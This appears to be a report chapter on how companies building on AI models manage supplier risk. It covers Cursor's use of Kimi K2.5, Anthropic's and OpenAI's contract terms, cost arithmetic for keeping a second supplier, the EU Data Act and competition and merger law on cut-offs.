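Composer 2 also came with a new dependency. Soon after its release, a developer discovered that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot AI had published for anyone to download. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. A co-founder, Aman Sanger, admitted that the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start.

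Cursor can keep its copy of Moonshot's Kimi model but has no right to the next version, as with an open-source tool. Moonshot's licence also required products earning more than $20 million a month to display Kimi's name prominently. Cursor earned far more than that, and said it had met the terms through Fireworks AI, which hosted the model for it.

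## Contracts, second suppliers and the law

Cursor could afford to train its own model to depend less on its suppliers, but most companies that build on AI models can't. They have to rely on contracts, other suppliers and the law.

### What a contract can cover

Small customers usually accept a supplier's standard terms. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic can end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice and change its published prices 30 days after posting the new ones. It can suspend access immediately if the law forbids it to serve the customer, if serving the customer would cost it materially more, or if one of its own vendors cuts it off.

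A customer that lost access under these terms would recover little. Anthropic doesn't break the contract by giving notice, so it would owe no damages. Even if it did, its liability excludes lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, and cannot exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer paid $1 million a year and lost $200,000 a day, its losses would reach that limit in five days, even if the contract let it claim them.

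Large customers can negotiate better terms, but each term leaves something out:

| Term | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Supplier ends the contract | Sudden suspensions; reduced capacity |
| Change of control | A rival buys the supplier | A supplier that becomes a rival without a sale |
| Price cap | Higher price per unit | Heavier use; lower quality |
| Future versions | Supplier withholds new models | New models that suit the customer less |
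| Data export | Loss of records | Loss of functions and tuned prompts |
| Source-code escrow | Supplier fails or ends support | A healthy supplier that cuts the customer off |

Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's capacity without ending its supply, so a customer needs a guaranteed minimum capacity as well as a long notice period. Neither term helps against a government order like the one in June 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small technology outlet, warned customers at the time that standard service agreements typically don't cover such events.

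A change-of-control clause can protect either side. The one in Cursor's contract protected OpenAI by letting it end the contract when Cursor got a new owner. Anthropic's standard terms already let it end a contract on 30 days' notice, so it has little need for such a clause. A customer would want a clause that guarantees service, perhaps for a year, if a rival buys its supplier. That could have helped Neptune's customers, who had about three months to move after OpenAI bought the company.

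A price cap limits the price per token but not the number of tokens a task takes, which nearly doubled across the releases of Qwen Code. A fixed cap may also become useless as prices fall. A supplier's promise to charge no more than it charges other customers would be more useful, though harder to check.

Access to future versions matters more for models than for most software, because new models overtake old ones within months. Microsoft's access is unusually well protected. Its licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive but runs through 2032, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft End Exclusivity*. Microsoft got those rights as a major investor and OpenAI's main cloud provider. An ordinary toolmaker could more realistically ask for new models on the day other business customers get them.

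Standard terms offer little protection if a service gets worse. Under a 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, a customer that learned of an update materially reducing what the service could do had five business days to decide whether to leave, and had to give 30 days' notice if it chose to. Its remedy was therefore to switch suppliers at its own expense.

In source-code escrow, a third party holds a copy of the supplier's code and releases it to the customer under agreed conditions, usually if the supplier goes bankrupt or ends support. This suits a proprietary code host or test system, as long as someone keeps the copy current and checks that it works. It adds little for open-source tools like Bun and uv, whose code is already public. A lab is unlikely to put a frontier model in escrow, and most customers would lack the computers and staff to run it.

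### What a second supplier is worth

Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing a supplier on 76 days' notice, the period OpenAI gave Cursor. Moving to another supplier takes 120 days, and the company loses $200,000 for each day without one. It would go 44 days without a supplier and lose $8.8 million. With a 5% chance of that happening each year, the average loss is $440,000 a year. Judging by average losses alone, that is the most the company should pay per year to be ready to switch.

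Let *p* be the yearly chance of a cut-off, *L* the daily loss, *T* the migration time in days and *N* the notice in days. As long as *T* is longer than *N*, readiness is worth up to

*p* × *L* × (*T* − *N*)

With the figures above, each uncovered day adds $10,000 a year:

| Migration time | 5 days' notice | 30 days' notice | 76 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $250,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 60 days | $550,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
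| 120 days | $1,150,000 | $900,000 | $440,000 |
| 180 days | $1,750,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,040,000 |

A company that has Anthropic's standard 30 days' notice and needs 120 days to migrate would gain $460,000 a year by negotiating the notice period up to 76 days. It would gain the same amount by cutting its migration time by 46 days, and it wouldn't need the supplier's consent. Once a company can migrate within the notice period, migrating even faster helps only if the supplier can cut it off without notice.

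Nobody knows the chance of a cut-off, but a company can work out how likely one must be to justify the cost of preparing for it. If readiness costs $250,000 a year and would prevent the whole $8.8 million loss, it is worth paying for when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 2.8%. A start-up that couldn't survive an $8.8 million loss should pay for readiness even when the chance is lower, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average.

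The second supplier may fail at the same time as the first. If there is a one-in-five chance of that, readiness is worth $352,000 instead of $440,000. Both could fail if their models share a cloud provider, as Marciniak warns, or if the government restricts them both. In the June 2026 case, the government restricted new models from two labs within weeks. A model that the company can download and run itself would be a more independent backup, though perhaps a weaker one.

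A second supplier is also useful when the first one stays, because a credible threat to leave makes it harder for the first supplier to exploit the company's dependence. If that threat lowers a $10 million annual bill by 3%, the company saves $300,000 a year. But a company that splits its purchases may lose a volume discount.

Cursor already had this protection when OpenAI gave notice, which is why *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) calls the break a policy dispute rather than a technical dependence.

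### Technical measures and their costs

A company can shorten migration by writing its product for a common interface, using only the functions that all its possible suppliers offer. It then loses whatever makes its main supplier better or cheaper. Suppose cached prompts would save it 20% of a $5 million annual bill, but the backup supplier doesn't support them. Giving up that $1 million saving would cost more than twice the $440,000 that readiness to switch is worth. The company would do better to use the cache and keep a simpler version for emergencies, although its engineers would then have to maintain both.

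A routing layer sends each request to one of several models and can switch automatically if one fails. Suppose each of two labs is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent and the router is down 0.1% of the time, the whole system is down for about nine hours a year, nearly all of it because of the router. If the router were down 1% of the time, a company would have less downtime connecting directly to one lab.

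The router is also a security risk, as the LiteLLM compromise showed, because it may hold the keys to every supplier's service. A company can reduce both risks by running the router itself and keeping a direct connection to its main lab, but it then has to maintain the router and test the connection.

A company can pin the versions of the packages it uses and keep its own copies, known as a mirror. It can then keep installing them if a registry fails or an owner withdraws a package. Storage is cheap, but somebody has to watch for security fixes and apply them. If that takes a quarter of an engineer's time, at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier, it costs $125,000 a year. Pinning and mirroring keep the current version working but don't improve it, so they protect the company only temporarily if the owner stops maintaining the tool.

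Regular tests on a second model show where it behaves differently, and finding this out is the slowest part of moving an agent. Running 500 typical tasks a month at $2 each costs $12,000 a year. Studying the failures and adjusting the prompts may take a fifth of an engineer's time, which costs another $100,000. If this cuts migration from 120 days to 76, the company spends $112,000 to avoid an average loss of $440,000. A product that only sends short prompts may already be so quick to migrate that an occasional test is enough.

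### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 12, 2025, and gives customers of online "data processing services" a right to leave. *Switching between data processing services*, an annotated copy of the rules by the law firm Hannes Snellman, sets out the procedure. A provider can require at most two months' notice before a switch begins. It then has 30 days to help the customer move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the move, and the customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

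The right to leave applies even if the contract has years left to run, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The provider may still charge a penalty for early termination. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, says the penalty must be reasonable and proportionate, but that nobody has settled how to calculate it. A large penalty could undo much of the benefit of the right to leave.

From January 12, 2027, providers can no longer charge for the switch itself, including for transferring the data out. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that customers must still pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) adds that providers may still bill customers who use two services in parallel for the cost of data transfers. The law therefore does more to lower the cost of leaving a supplier than the cost of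 keeping a second one.

Only providers of basic computing infrastructure must help the customer achieve similar functions on the new service. Others must offer open interfaces and export data in a common machine-readable format. The provider does not have to rebuild the customer's product elsewhere. These rules would help a customer leaving Pierre's Code Storage more than one whose agent depends on how a particular model behaves, because exporting data doesn't make another model behave the same way.

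It is unclear whether the Act covers model APIs. The Commission's test is whether a service gives customers on-demand access to shared computing resources that can grow or shrink with their needs. A model API seems to fit, since customers can start using it within minutes and buy as much or as little as they want. But a lab could argue that it sells a model's answers rather than access to computers. The Next Web noted in August 2026 that nobody had ruled on the question. Tools that run on the customer's own machine, such as Bun and uv, fall outside the definition.

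The larger gap is that the Act helps customers leave but doesn't oblige providers to keep serving customers. The rules describe switching as a "customer-driven operation". A customer that had received notice that its provider was ending the contract could try to start a switch, because the provider must continue the service during the transition. But the rules don't clearly make that duty override the provider's right to end the contract.

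The European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms* (2025) also includes model clauses for cloud contracts, which companies are free to change or ignore. One clause would stop a provider from changing its terms unilaterally except in narrow circumstances, which would conflict with the 30-day changes in Anthropic's standard terms. Taylor Wessing doubts that many providers will adopt the clauses for now, because they favour customers and go beyond what the law requires.

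The EU may soon weaken some of these rights through the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify its digital laws. The proposal would exempt custom-made services, other than basic infrastructure, from most switching duties if their contracts were signed before September 12, 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* reports that a compromise text from the member states would also expressly address early-termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations between the EU institutions come next.

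The Omnibus would also repeal a 2019 regulation on online platforms, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. That regulation generally requires suppliers that cut customers off to give 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons. But it covers services that connect businesses with consumers, such as app stores, so it would not have helped Cursor keep OpenAI's models. A draft committee opinion from the European Parliament (2026) supports keeping safeguards against unfair suspension and warns that broad exemptions could weaken customers' right to move their data.

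### Duties to supply a rival

Companies can normally choose their customers, but competition law sometimes limits that freedom for a dominant supplier. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that the rival had to share it only if the network was indispensable, refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the newspaper, and the rival had no objective reason to refuse. The newspaper could instead be delivered by post or sold in shops, even if those options were less convenient.

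The Court was more generous to customers in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Google had refused to let an Italian app for finding electric car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars. The Court held that when a dominant company builds a platform for others to use, refusing access can be illegal even if the platform isn't indispensable. The owner can still refuse if the connection would endanger security or be technically impossible, and it can ask for a fair payment.

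Labs build their APIs for other companies to use, so this reasoning suits a toolmaker that loses access to a model. But the toolmaker would first have to prove that the lab was dominant, which would be hard while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely and programmers switch between their models within months. OpenAI could also have defended its notice to Cursor by citing its concerns about misuse.

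Competition authorities can more easily act against platforms with fewer rivals. In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI chatbots. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December to suspend the change while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. In February 2026, the Commission said it also planned to order Meta to allow access during its investigation. The dispute matters to toolmakers because a lab that sells both a model and a coding agent raises the same question of whether a company may deny competitors access to a product they rely on.

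US law gives customers less help. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that had ended a profitable joint ski ticket with a smaller rival and refused to sell the rival its lift tickets even at full price. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court placed that case "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Courts now generally look for a monopolist that gave up short-term profit to weaken a rival.

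A 2013 appeals case, *Novell v. Microsoft*, resembles the situation of a toolmaker that builds on a lab's API. Microsoft had shared part of Windows 95's programming interface with outside developers. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, had been building on it when Microsoft withdrew it. Novell lost because it couldn't show that Microsoft had sacrificed short-term profit.

This approach can make the most tempting cut-offs the easiest to defend. If a cut-off moves enough users to the lab's own agent to be profitable immediately, the lab has an ordinary commercial reason for it. If the lab loses money at first, a court has more reason to suspect the lab of trying to exclude a rival. Even then, a legitimate purpose such as preventing distillation could justify the loss.

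EU and US law also differ on margin squeezes. EU law can forbid them if the supplier is dominant. In *linkLine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected margin-squeeze claims where the supplier had no duty to deal with its rivals and its own retail price was not predatory. A toolmaker that objected to cheap Claude Code subscriptions would therefore have a better argument in Europe, but only if it could show that Anthropic was dominant.

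### How merger reviews judge foreclosure

Regulators can act earlier when the risk comes from an acquisition. Under the European Commission's 2008 guidelines, they ask whether the merged company could deny rivals something important, whether doing so would be profitable, and whether competition would suffer. Vertical arithmetic helps them assess profitability. Under the 2023 US guidelines, regulators also consider whether the buyer would gain access to rivals' sensitive information, which was Google's concern about Scale.

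The Commission applied this test to developer infrastructure when Microsoft bought GitHub. It considered whether Microsoft would favour its own tools on GitHub and limit connections to competing ones. It approved the purchase without conditions in October 2018 because it expected developers to leave if Microsoft made GitHub less open. GitHub has stayed open to competing tools, but the Commission could hardly have judged then how owning GitHub would later help Microsoft sell coding agents.

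On this test, Anthropic's purchase of Bun looks fairly harmless, since rivals can keep using and changing the code. Regulators may never examine such deals. In 2026, US law generally required companies to report a purchase in advance only if it was worth more than $133.9 million. OpenAI said its purchases of Astral and Pierre needed regulatory approval, which suggests that they cost more, although other countries have different thresholds.

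Merger review can also miss threats from outside suppliers, because it concentrates on what the merged company might do. When SpaceX bought Cursor, a regulator could have asked whether Cursor would favour Grok over rival models. But the threat to customers came from OpenAI, which had no part in the deal. Anthropic likewise cut Windsurf's supply in response to a proposed purchase by OpenAI that never went through. Regulators can impose conditions on the buyer when they approve a deal, but those conditions don't bind outside suppliers who object to the buyer.

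Regulators have studied AI partnerships more often than they have changed them. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The report imposed no remedies, but the staff warned that such partnerships could raise the labs' switching costs, limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information.

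Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had substantial influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. A month earlier, the CMA had cleared IBM's purchase of HashiCorp, the owner of Terraform.

Deals in which a buyer hires a team and licenses its technology, as Google did with Windsurf, are harder to classify. In 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection counted as a merger, but allowed it. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said his agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid review.

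The Commission's approval of Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in December 2024 may be the best guide to how it would judge Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Run:ai makes software that divides work among AI chips, and the Commission considered whether Nvidia would make its chips work less well with competing software. It approved the deal without conditions, partly because customers had other programs to choose from. That argument would be weaker for Hugging Face because its site has a leading position.
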